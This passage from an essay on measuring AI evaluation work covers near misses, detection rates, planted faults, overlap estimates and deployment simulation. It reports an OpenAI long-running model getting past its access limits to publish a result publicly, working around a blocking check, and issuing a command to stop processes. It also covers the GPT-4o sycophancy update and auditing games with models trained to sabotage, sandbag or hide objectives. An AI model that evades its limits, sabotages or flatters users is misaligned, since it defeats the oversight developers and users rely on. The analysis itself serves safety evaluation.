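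Some reassurance is reasonable after surviving a hazard, because survival is evidence that the hazard is small, but that evidence is usually very weak. Suppose an executive thinks a fault does serious harm in either 10% or 1% of cases, and considers the two rates equally likely. After one harmless case, the probability of the 10% rate should fall only from 50% to about 48%.

Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters made choices about flood insurance. Among both the public and the specialists, people who had experienced a near miss chose less cover than people who had not, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

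The effect of a near miss depends on how people hear about it. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants faced a hurricane threat, some after reading about an earlier near miss. Those who read that the earlier storm did no damage were the least likely to protect themselves and were more optimistic in general. The reassurance disappeared when the description included something visibly bad. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if people take it as proof that the system can cope and "vulnerable" if they take it as a disaster that almost happened, so the same event can be classed either way.

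These experiments relied mostly on imagined situations, and people may behave differently in real ones. Dillon cites a study of South Carolina, where Hurricane Bertha prompted evacuations in 1996 and then missed the state. When Hurricane Fran threatened later that year, the earlier false alarm had only a minor effect on people's decisions to leave. Nobody in this line of research tested a board deciding whether to release an AI model.

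I would change how near misses appear in a board paper, because it's easy to do. A typical entry might read: "In March the assistant tried to send a customer's address to someone else. The filter worked and no customer was affected." A better one would be: "In March the assistant wrote a customer's address into a reply to someone else. One filter and one human check were there to stop it, and in tests they let through about one such reply in 20." Both are accurate, but the board can see from the second what it was relying on.

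An evaluation team could also abuse this finding by describing every near miss as a disaster that almost happened. The experiments show that a frightening account makes people more cautious, but not that it makes their judgement more accurate. A grade that someone outside the team can check, reported with the barriers that held, helps the board match its concern to the evidence.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

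Safety departments have long had another argument for counting near misses. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many managers concluded that reducing the 300 would prevent the one. If this held for AI, a developer could claim to have averted one disaster for every 300 harmless failures it counted.

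Later studies found other ratios. ForConstructionPros' *Improve Jobsite Safety by Getting Workers to Report Near Misses* cites an analysis of 1.75 million incident reports from 297 organisations, which found ten minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 harmless events for every serious accident. British government researchers in 1993 found seven minor injuries and 189 harmless events for every injury that kept someone off work. The studies used different categories, so they do not directly contradict one another, but they establish no fixed ratio that applies across workplaces, let alone to AI.

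Heinrich's critics, among them the safety engineer Fred Manuele, also object to the evidence for his ratio. Nobody has found the original files, and successive editions of Heinrich's book describe the basis for the ratio differently. Heinrich stated the ratio for accidents of the same kind happening to the same person, but managers later applied it much more broadly.

The greater weakness is the inference from the ratio that preventing small accidents will prevent large ones. Small accidents can outnumber large ones by 300 to one even if the two have entirely different causes. Handrails and non-slip floors prevent many minor injuries without making a chemical explosion less likely. At BP's Texas City refinery, managers had taken declining injury rates as a sign of safety before an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. Those rates reflected slips, falls and cuts, and gave little indication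 of whether process equipment was being overfilled.

A near miss that shares its causes with a large accident can be a better warning than thousands of unrelated minor injuries. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

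An AI team should group its near misses by cause and trigger before drawing conclusions from their number. The team can learn almost nothing from three hundred rude replies about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. But if the same check stopped three hundred attempts to use a tool without permission, the team has good reason to find out how often that check fails.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

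OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is one of the fullest accounts of near misses published by a developer. It concerns a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI tested the model, then gave a limited number of staff access under monitoring. The company paused access after the model did things in use that the evaluations had not captured.

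Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its instructions were to post a result only to an internal channel, but it got past the limits on its outside access and published the result on a public code website. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and worked around a check that had blocked it. OpenAI explains that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Tests meant for shorter tasks can easily miss this.

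Under the sorting rule, the publication counts as an incident, even though it happened during an internal evaluation and did little harm. OpenAI lost control over whether and when to publish some of its research, and although it closed the posting quickly, other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The event was also a near miss for a worse leak. Nothing in the account suggests that any barrier would have stopped the model from publishing something more sensitive in the same way, so the remaining barriers would rate as minimal at best in the aviation matrix.

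OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, added a monitor that follows the work from start to finish and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. To check the monitor, staff replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious circumvention.

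One of these low-severity misses shows why severity and nearness need separate grades. The model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on the machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. If the most likely result was a minor loss of work, the aviation matrix would score the event 100, the highest in that severity row, because only luck prevented the harm. If the machine could have been running a colleague's long experiment, the developer might place the event one row higher, at 500. OpenAI's low grade may be right about the potential damage, but it doesn't reflect that only a timeout prevented it.

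The account does not give a severity scale or the number of sessions, failures or replays, so readers cannot work out how often the model misbehaved or how much the safeguards improved. OpenAI notes that replaying a session does not always lead the model to attempt the same thing again, so some of the improvement could be chance. It reports that better results on the new tests were associated with safer behaviour in use, but publishes no data for this.

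These failures escaped the tests run before internal use, since the model's first users found them, but they would count as catches for a later public release if the fixes hold. Credit for finding them belongs to the decision to start with a few monitored users. If OpenAI later stops another model because it fails one of the new tests, the evaluation team can claim that catch, and the record should show that the test came from a near miss.

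### What developers have to report

OpenAI chose to publish this account. The laws that require developers to report failures mostly apply after someone has suffered harm.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Only the deception |
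| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same events | 72 hours | Only the deception |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, meaning failures that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay for the most capable general models; usually 15 days at most for high-risk systems, once those rules apply | No |
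| EU code of practice for general models | The Act's serious incidents, including serious breaches of the model's security | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Some security breaches |

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Near misses fall under its deception clause, which covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. But the clause excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, so developers need not report the failures that such tests catch.

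The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The summaries could include near misses, though the law does not require developers to report each one.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature approved in June 2025 was broader than California's law and would have covered many near misses. It included certain events, such as a critical failure of a developer's controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

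Under the EU's AI Act, an incident counts as serious only if it led to one of the listed harms. The code of practice, which developers of general models can voluntarily sign to show that they comply, goes a little further. Its five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches also applies when a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, even if nobody has misused the copy. The code also treats a near miss as a possible reason to update a model's risk report, but sets no deadline for reporting near misses. European cybersecurity law already defines near misses and lets organisations report them voluntarily, so lawmakers could use it as a template if they wanted similar rules for AI.

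The case of OpenAI's long-running model shows how narrow these duties are. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out most of California's categories. The deception clause might apply to the model's attempts to get round a check, but the model had openly told its user what it was doing, so a lawyer could argue that it wasn't deceptive. The state would also have to show that the behaviour materially increased a catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, even though it had considered the same events serious enough to withdraw its own staff's access to the model.

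## Measuring what the tests find, miss and add

Records of findings and near misses describe individual failures, but people who set budgets also need to know how well the tests work overall. The number of findings is a poor measure of this. If one team reports 40 failures in its model and another reports 10, the first team may have tested more thoroughly, had a worse model, or counted every variant of one fault separately.

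Software engineers have had the same trouble with fault counts. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes two releases of a large system in which testers found almost all the faults in parts of the program that later ran almost without fault. A manager who took a high count as a sign of poor quality would have distrusted the most reliable parts. Biyani and Santhanam found the reverse in four releases of another large product, where the parts with more faults before release also had more afterwards. A high count before release therefore does not show, on its own, whether a part will be reliable afterwards.

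A long list of findings can also look complete when it isn't. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) planted security flaws in program files and asked five language models to list every flaw. In C files, Llama 3.3 found 94% of the flaws when each file had one, but only 46%, or about four per file, when each had nine. Nearly everything it listed was correct, so checking the lists would not have revealed the missed flaws. In Python, however, Llama found a larger share of the flaws in files that had more of them. Newer models probably miss fewer flaws.

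### The share caught before release

The simplest way to estimate a detection rate needs two counts:

share caught = F / (F + E)

The share of failures caught before release is F/(F + E), where F is the number testers found before release and E is the number they missed that came to light within a fixed period afterwards, such as 90 days. If testers found 18 serious failures and 6 more emerged in the next 90 days, the share caught is 18/24, or 75%. F includes failures the developer knew about but didn't fix before releasing the system, because testers still found them.

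The figure is usually too high, since a failure that nobody has discovered is in neither count. It also falls as more escapes are discovered. If the 6 escapes have become 12 after a year, the same testing scores 60%, so releases are comparable only when their escapes are counted over equal periods. A small user base also inflates the figure, because a product with a thousand users may go 90 days without anyone triggering a fault that a hundred million users would trigger within hours.

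The easiest way to inflate the share is to log trivial findings. If the same team also logs 76 clumsy phrasings, and nobody reports any after release, its score rises from 75% to 94% (94/100) even though it is no better at catching serious failures. Reporting a separate figure for each severity grade prevents this, provided the team set the grades before testing.

### How an over-flattering model got through

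In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic, meaning inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for a while, but no test in the release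 process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched the update.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined badly. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also drew on those ratings, so it probably favoured the same agreeableness that training had overdone, and a good result was weak evidence that the model was fine.

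Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It planned an extra trial with volunteers for some releases.

A team calculating its share caught has to decide how to count such a case. If "slightly off" counts as a finding, the failure moves from E to F and the score improves, even though every user still received the faulty model. A sensible rule is to count a warning as a finding only if it describes the failure well enough for someone to look for it and fix it. Under that rule, the GPT-4o update was an escape. The record should still mention the warning, because it suggests an improvement that would take little time: giving uneasy testers a day to work out what bothers them and build a test for it.

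### Planted faults

A developer can estimate what its tests miss without waiting for faults to appear after release. Someone outside the testing team plants faults in a copy of the model or product, and the testers look for faults without knowing which ones are planted.

Suppose that person plants 10 faults, and the testers find 7 of them along with 21 real faults. The testers found 70% of the planted faults. If they are equally good at finding real ones, 21 is 70% of the real total, which must be about 30 (21 ÷ 0.7), so they missed about 9.

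Ten planted faults allow only a rough estimate. Allowing for chance, a team that finds 7 of 10 could have a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%, which puts the real total between 23 and 60. Finding 70 of 100 would narrow the range for the total to between 27 and 35.

*Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, from Simon Fraser University, states that the whole calculation depends on the planted faults being like the real ones. If they aren't, a larger sample does not help. People tend to plant faults they can easily imagine, and testers can easily imagine those too. The real faults that remain as testing goes on are harder to find, according to lecture slides from Colorado State University. Suppose testers find 70% of the planted faults and 21 real ones. The calculation then gives a total of 30 real faults, with 9 missed. If the testers in fact found only 35% of the real faults, the total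 is 60 and they missed 39.

Failures that reached release make good planted faults because they have already got past the tests once. OpenAI could, for example, give new testers the withdrawn GPT-4o update under another name and see whether they can say what is wrong with it.

Anyone who plants a fault in a model should confirm that it is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 publicly available models that other researchers had trained to misbehave in specific ways. Only 7 showed the behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, a threshold set in advance. Some of the other 6 may misbehave less often, but testers who report nothing wrong with one of these models may be right.

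The testers should also get some copies without planted faults. A team that declares every model faulty will find all 10 planted faults, and only its false alarms on the clean copies will show that it can't tell the difference. A test can also be so cautious that it misses most real problems. *CleanScore* (2026) examines a method for detecting whether a model does better on the published form of a benchmark's questions. In simulations without this advantage, the method raised a false alarm at most 0.4% of the time. But when the simulation included a ten-point advantage and the audit covered 200 items, the method detected it in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another. A clean result from an audit of that size would be almost no evidence that a model lacks the advantage, and the researchers planned a larger audit.

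### Auditing games

Researchers usually plant a fault in an AI model by training it to misbehave. In an auditing game, one group does this and another investigates the model without knowing what the first group did.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the way training scores its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams uncovered the objective. The teams could not play again because they knew the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic built some and gave them the same model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) reports that access to tools for reading the model's internal activity and to a search engine for its training data was key to winning.

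AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring one country's interests. An AI agent investigates each model and then makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it.

Three other papers included clean cases and could therefore count false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's own pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, asked investigators to pick out models that concealed their abilities. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) had people judge whether a researcher had deliberately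 corrupted an experiment.

| Game | Auditors | Planted faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hidden objective | Four human teams | Three teams found it | Not counted |
| The same model, in Anthropic's later work | AI agents | In 13% of attempts alone; 42% when many agents pooled their work | Not counted |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent | In 35.5% of attempts using only chat; 58.0% with the best additional tool | Not counted |
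| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent, for two hours | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first round | Three or four people, for 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Shenoy and colleagues | 25 people with AI help, for 90 minutes per audit | Flagged in 51% of audits | In 31% of audits |

These results vary too much to support a general detection rate for AI audits. Much of the difference probably comes from how hard the faults were to see. The saboteurs in Anthropic's test did not try to hide, whereas Taylor's and Shenoy's auditors faced people trying to fool them. In a second round, Taylor's investigators could also train the models, and after another 80 person-hours they correctly classified two of the five. Taylor and colleagues warn that their game is too small to yield a detection rate.

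The test by Treutlein and colleagues is the most useful to a budget committee because it tried a procedure that a developer uses before release. It also shows how obvious faults can hide subtle ones. Anthropic's automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations but, on its own, exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single conversations almost always flagged the sabotage. However, all five models, including the clean ones, misbehaved in various erratic ways, so the sabotage did not show up in the averages or the overall summary. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

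In AuditBench, the agent's success rate depended heavily on how the hidden behavior was planted in the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, so a company could more than double its apparent detection rate by testing on the easiest type instead of the hardest. These rates also overstate the agent's performance because an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right. A real release team would have to investigate the wrong guesses too.

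Extra tools sometimes made the agent less successful. One planted behaviour was deferring to users even when they are wrong, which is close to what OpenAI missed in GPT-4o. Using only chat, the agent identified it in 17 of 64 attempts. With summaries from an automated tool that holds long test conversations, it succeeded in 41. But the same summaries reduced its success on another behaviour, withholding information to protect animals, from 60 attempts to 37, and its overall success fell slightly. The agent tended to follow the tool's suggestions instead of exploring for itself. An average can therefore hide what a test contributes, so the results for each type of fault are worth keeping.

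False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose one experiment in 100 is corrupt and auditors perform as they did in Shenoy and colleagues' study. Out of 10,000 experiments, they would flag 51 of the 100 corrupt ones and 3,069 of the 9,900 sound ones. Fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct, and investigating the rest would cost money.

AI auditors are improving, so a detection rate measured with last year's auditor is probably out of date. A team should repeat the measurement when it changes its tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 31.8% of the flaws planted in Shenoy's experiments, against 17.4% for the human auditors, even though the humans had AI help and could run their own experiments. With so few experiments, chance could explain the difference.

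### Overlap between two teams

If two teams test the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many failures both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark.

Suppose Team A finds 20 faults, Team B finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. Team B found 10 of Team A's 20, so its detection rate seems to be about 50%. Its 15 findings should then be about half of all the faults, which makes 30 in total:

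total ≈ (A × B) / both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different faults (20 + 15 − 10) out of an estimated 30, so about 5 remain that neither has found. With counts this small, chance alone could throw the estimate off, and the true total could be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

The same lists show what each team contributed. Team B alone found 5 of the faults, and Team A alone found 10. If each team claims everything on its list, they report 35 catches between them, although they found only 25 different faults. The lists also help to set u, the discount for other checks. Team A also found 10 of Team B's 15 faults, so u for Team B's findings should average no more than a third if Team A would have reported in time. Anthropic's and Apollo Research's tests of Claude Opus 4 largely exposed the same behaviour, and the two could have made this calculation if they had published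 matching lists.

The estimate of 30 assumes that the teams work independently, and it is most dangerously wrong when they share a blind spot. Suppose the model really has 50 faults, and 20 of them appear only in very long conversations, which neither team tried. The teams will still find 20 and 15 faults, with 10 in common, and will still estimate a total of 30. They will think they missed 5 faults when they actually missed 25. OpenAI's offline evaluations and its A/B test of GPT-4o both failed to detect sycophancy, so their agreement was not evidence that the model was free of it.

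The estimate can be badly wrong even if each team has some chance of finding every fault. If there are 20 obvious faults, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance, then each team will find about 18, with about 13 in common. The formula gives a total of 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so they seem to have missed only 2, but they have missed 17, nearly all of them subtle.

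Shenoy's experiments show how common shared blind spots can be. Three to six people audited each experiment, yet 16 of the 33 planted flaws were missed by all of them. With a partial diagnosis counted as half, one auditor identified 21.9% of the flaws on average, and two together identified 33.9%. If all the flaws had been equally hard to find and the auditors had worked independently, two would have identified about 39%. An AI auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fully identified two flaws that no human had identified even in part.

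An estimate based on overlap can be wrong without any sign of it in the calculation. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from all of them. In a live trial, two of the logs tended to lose records at the same moments. When Theodoro used only those two, the range that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the state in which the agents had left the system raised this to 269 runs. This is a reason for developers to choose a second team that works differently from the first, for instance by reading transcripts from a limited trial while the first team attacks the model directly.

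The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work, so that one tests the model's advice and the other its use of tools, they will share few findings however thorough they are. With 2 findings in common instead of 10, the formula gives 150 faults. The estimate is also too high if the teams describe the same fault in different words and nobody notices, so whoever compares the lists should match faults by root cause.

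Software engineers have applied the method to documents that several people inspect for defects. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used real defects in students' requirements documents. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they still helped in deciding whether a document needed another inspection. An AI team could use the method to decide whether a model needs more testing. If two teams cover the same ground but find few of the same failures, more testing is needed. If they find many of the same failures, that is reassuring only to the extent that their methods differed.

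### Comparison by random assignment

None of these measures shows whether testing leads to fewer failures in use. The direct way to find out is to test a random selection of products, leave the rest untested, and compare the two groups' failures in use.

Workplace safety inspections show why random selection matters. Inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had a bad year. Since a bad year is partly bad luck, injuries would probably fall the following year even without an inspection, so a before-and-after comparison can overstate the inspection's effect. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can understate it, because inspectors go to the more dangerous workplaces.

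*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoids both problems because California's safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random. The researchers compared 409 workplaces that the regulator had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress. The researchers found no damage to sales, credit ratings or firms' survival, and no effect on jobs or wages.

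The uninspected group provided an estimate of what would have happened without inspections, so nobody had to identify the particular injuries that inspections prevented. An evaluation team has no such comparison when it argues for the value of a single catch. The 9% also includes every way in which inspections work, such as managers tidying up because an inspector has come.

A developer could give every model the standard tests and randomly choose which models also get an additional one, since it could hardly leave a powerful model untested for an experiment. The volunteer trial that OpenAI planned for some releases would be a good candidate for the additional test. Regulators have used random assignment even where the danger is high. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later trial by the same researchers, which covered a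 federal programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate.

The main obstacle is having too few releases. Suppose a company makes 40 product updates and randomly picks 20 to get an extra two-day session with expert testers. After release, those 20 average 1.5 serious failures each, and the others average 2.1. A gap this large, 29%, would appear by chance about one time in six even if the sessions did nothing. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the company would need about 80 updates in each group. By comparison, GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. Random assignment therefore suits companies with many small products, or several developers that pool their results, and it can't measure the effect on very rare disasters.

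Randomizing the order of tests is easier to arrange than randomly omitting some, because every model still gets every test. Developers usually fix faults as they go, so the second team never sees the faults the first team found, and developers can't tell from the two teams' lists which team is more useful. Suppose a developer randomly chooses whether the experts or the automated tests go first. When the experts go first, they find 6 faults on average and the automated tests then add 2. When the automated tests go first, they find 5 and the experts add 3. Without the expert sessions, the developer would therefore miss about 3 faults per model, although the experts might report 6 when they go first.

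Comparing tested and untested checkpoints from a single training run can understate how useful a test was. If testers find a fault in one checkpoint and the developer corrects the training data, the next checkpoint benefits whether or not anyone tests it. Randomizing between separate products is safer. A company could introduce a new test to one product a month, in random order, and compare the products that already have it with those still waiting.

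The count of remaining failures should come from a source outside the test being evaluated, such as user complaints or a final examination by people who did not help design the test. If the test's designers also designed the examination, they would probably leave out whatever they left out of the test.

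## Estimating how often a caught failure would have occurred

Random assignment can show what a test prevents across many products. To value a single catch, a team needs to estimate r, the number of failures per use that the model would have produced if it had shipped with the fault.

The failure rate on the test that exposed the fault is the easiest estimate to obtain, but it is usually far too high. Developers fill hard test sets with prompts that have caused failures before, because ordinary requests would rarely expose a fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its hard conversations are "not representative of average production traffic".

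*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 series on hard prompts and in ordinary ChatGPT use. GPT-5.1 gave a disallowed reply to 8.7% of the hard prompts about sexual content involving minors. In ordinary use, it gave such replies 9.4 times per 100,000, a rate about 900 times lower. Much of the gap is probably because few real conversations touch on the subject.

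The ratio between failure rates on hard prompts and in use varies, so dividing every hard-set score by 900 would not give a reliable estimate. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each failed 0.9% of the same kind of hard prompt, but in use GPT-5 failed 2.4 times per 100,000 replies and GPT-5.2 failed 7.2 times. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime but still failed 11.4 times per 100,000 replies in use.

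### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, estimate the rate from real conversations instead. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply. The researchers stop after one reply, because simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their early estimates.
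3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and record the share of replies that the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real replies from the new model and compare.

Keeping the grader unchanged after release matters because a stricter one would make an accurate forecast look too low. The unchanged grader can still make mistakes, and the forecast predicts only how many replies it will flag, so someone still has to check a sample of the flags by hand.

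The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast how often 20 categories of failure would occur: 11 kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine others, such as inventing a tool's results. They removed identifying details and excluded conversations with attached files, as well as those from business customers, outside developers' apps, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A fault that mainly affects companies could therefore be much more common than the forecast suggests.

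To value a catch, a team would run the replay on the model before and after the fix. Suppose the retailer's assistant from the earlier example leaks another customer's details in 20 of 400,000 replayed conversations before the fix and 5 of 400,000 after it. Then r is 5 per 100,000, and f, the share of the harm that the fix removed, is 0.75. The team can't carry out the fifth step for the unfixed version, because that version is never released, so it can judge its forecast only by the method's record on failures that did ship.

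### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at forecasting whether a failure would become more or less common. In 13 cases where a failure's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, OpenAI's hard prompts also gave a forecast. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the hard prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right about 84% of these changes.

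Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties. None of the models failed any hard prompt about extremism, so the score could not change, and harder prompts might have fixed this. If smaller changes are also counted, the simulation's lead narrows to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from three releases. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so a method can achieve a high correlation just by distinguishing common failures from rare ones. The correlation also doesn't reveal consistent underestimation, and would be perfect even if every forecast were five times too low.

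The size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at 1.5 times. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts came within a factor of two of the actual rate, and the other five were all too low. Some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 were these, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
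|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did about as well overall as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test of whether it was the better method gave p = 0.66. The data therefore do not support the claim that it was better, though they do not prove the two methods equal. The scoring rule gives most weight to common failures, so a few rows of the table determined the result. The simulation gained most on tool results, where it correctly predicted a threefold rise, and lost most on invented facts, where it predicted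 a halving that did not happen.

The actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation came closer to it than the no-change assumption did in 8 of them. In the 9 categories where the rate changed less, the simulation came closer in only 3. A team can't know before release which rates will change that much, so it should record both estimates for a familiar failure. The comparison matters less for a new kind of failure, because assuming no change would mean assuming a rate of about zero, which the test has already given reason to doubt.

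Outside testers cannot see OpenAI's traffic, but they can estimate failure rates by replaying public conversations. Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one.

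### What the forecasters had and had not seen

A forecast is good evidence only if nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They kept the same categories, measurement period, scoring rule and statistical tests, and nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April. The team therefore made the published forecasts without knowing the results, but too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding whether to release the model.

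The March forecasts could have informed that decision, but their record is weaker than that of the April forecasts. In the comparison with the hard prompts, the March forecasts gave p = 0.13 and the April forecasts gave p = 0.006.

After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes of their own. They had miscalculated the rates implied by the hard prompts, and the correction raised the April figure from 0.006 to 0.047. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Correcting that number raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66 for the comparison with no change. Both corrections made the method look worse, and the researchers published the results from all three stages. They do not treat the 0.047 as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the correction.

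A committee can ask any evaluation team for its first forecast with its date, each later version, and what the forecasters knew when they made each change.

### A forecast that was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browsing tool to do a sum while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over 100 million replies, that means 35,200 failures instead of the 1,700 forecast. The headline value of a catch is r × N × h, so using the forecast would have made it too low by the same factor, whatever price the team put on one failure.

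To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because users had written those messages to the same model, any remaining error had to come from the simulated surroundings. The surroundings explained most of the largest errors. If they had been perfect, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the replies through different software from the system that serves real users, and they have since corrected this.

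A developer can run much the same check before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model and comparing the simulated failure rate with the rate already measured in use. If the simulated rate for a known failure is 20 times too low, nobody should rely on the simulation to estimate that failure's rate in the new model.

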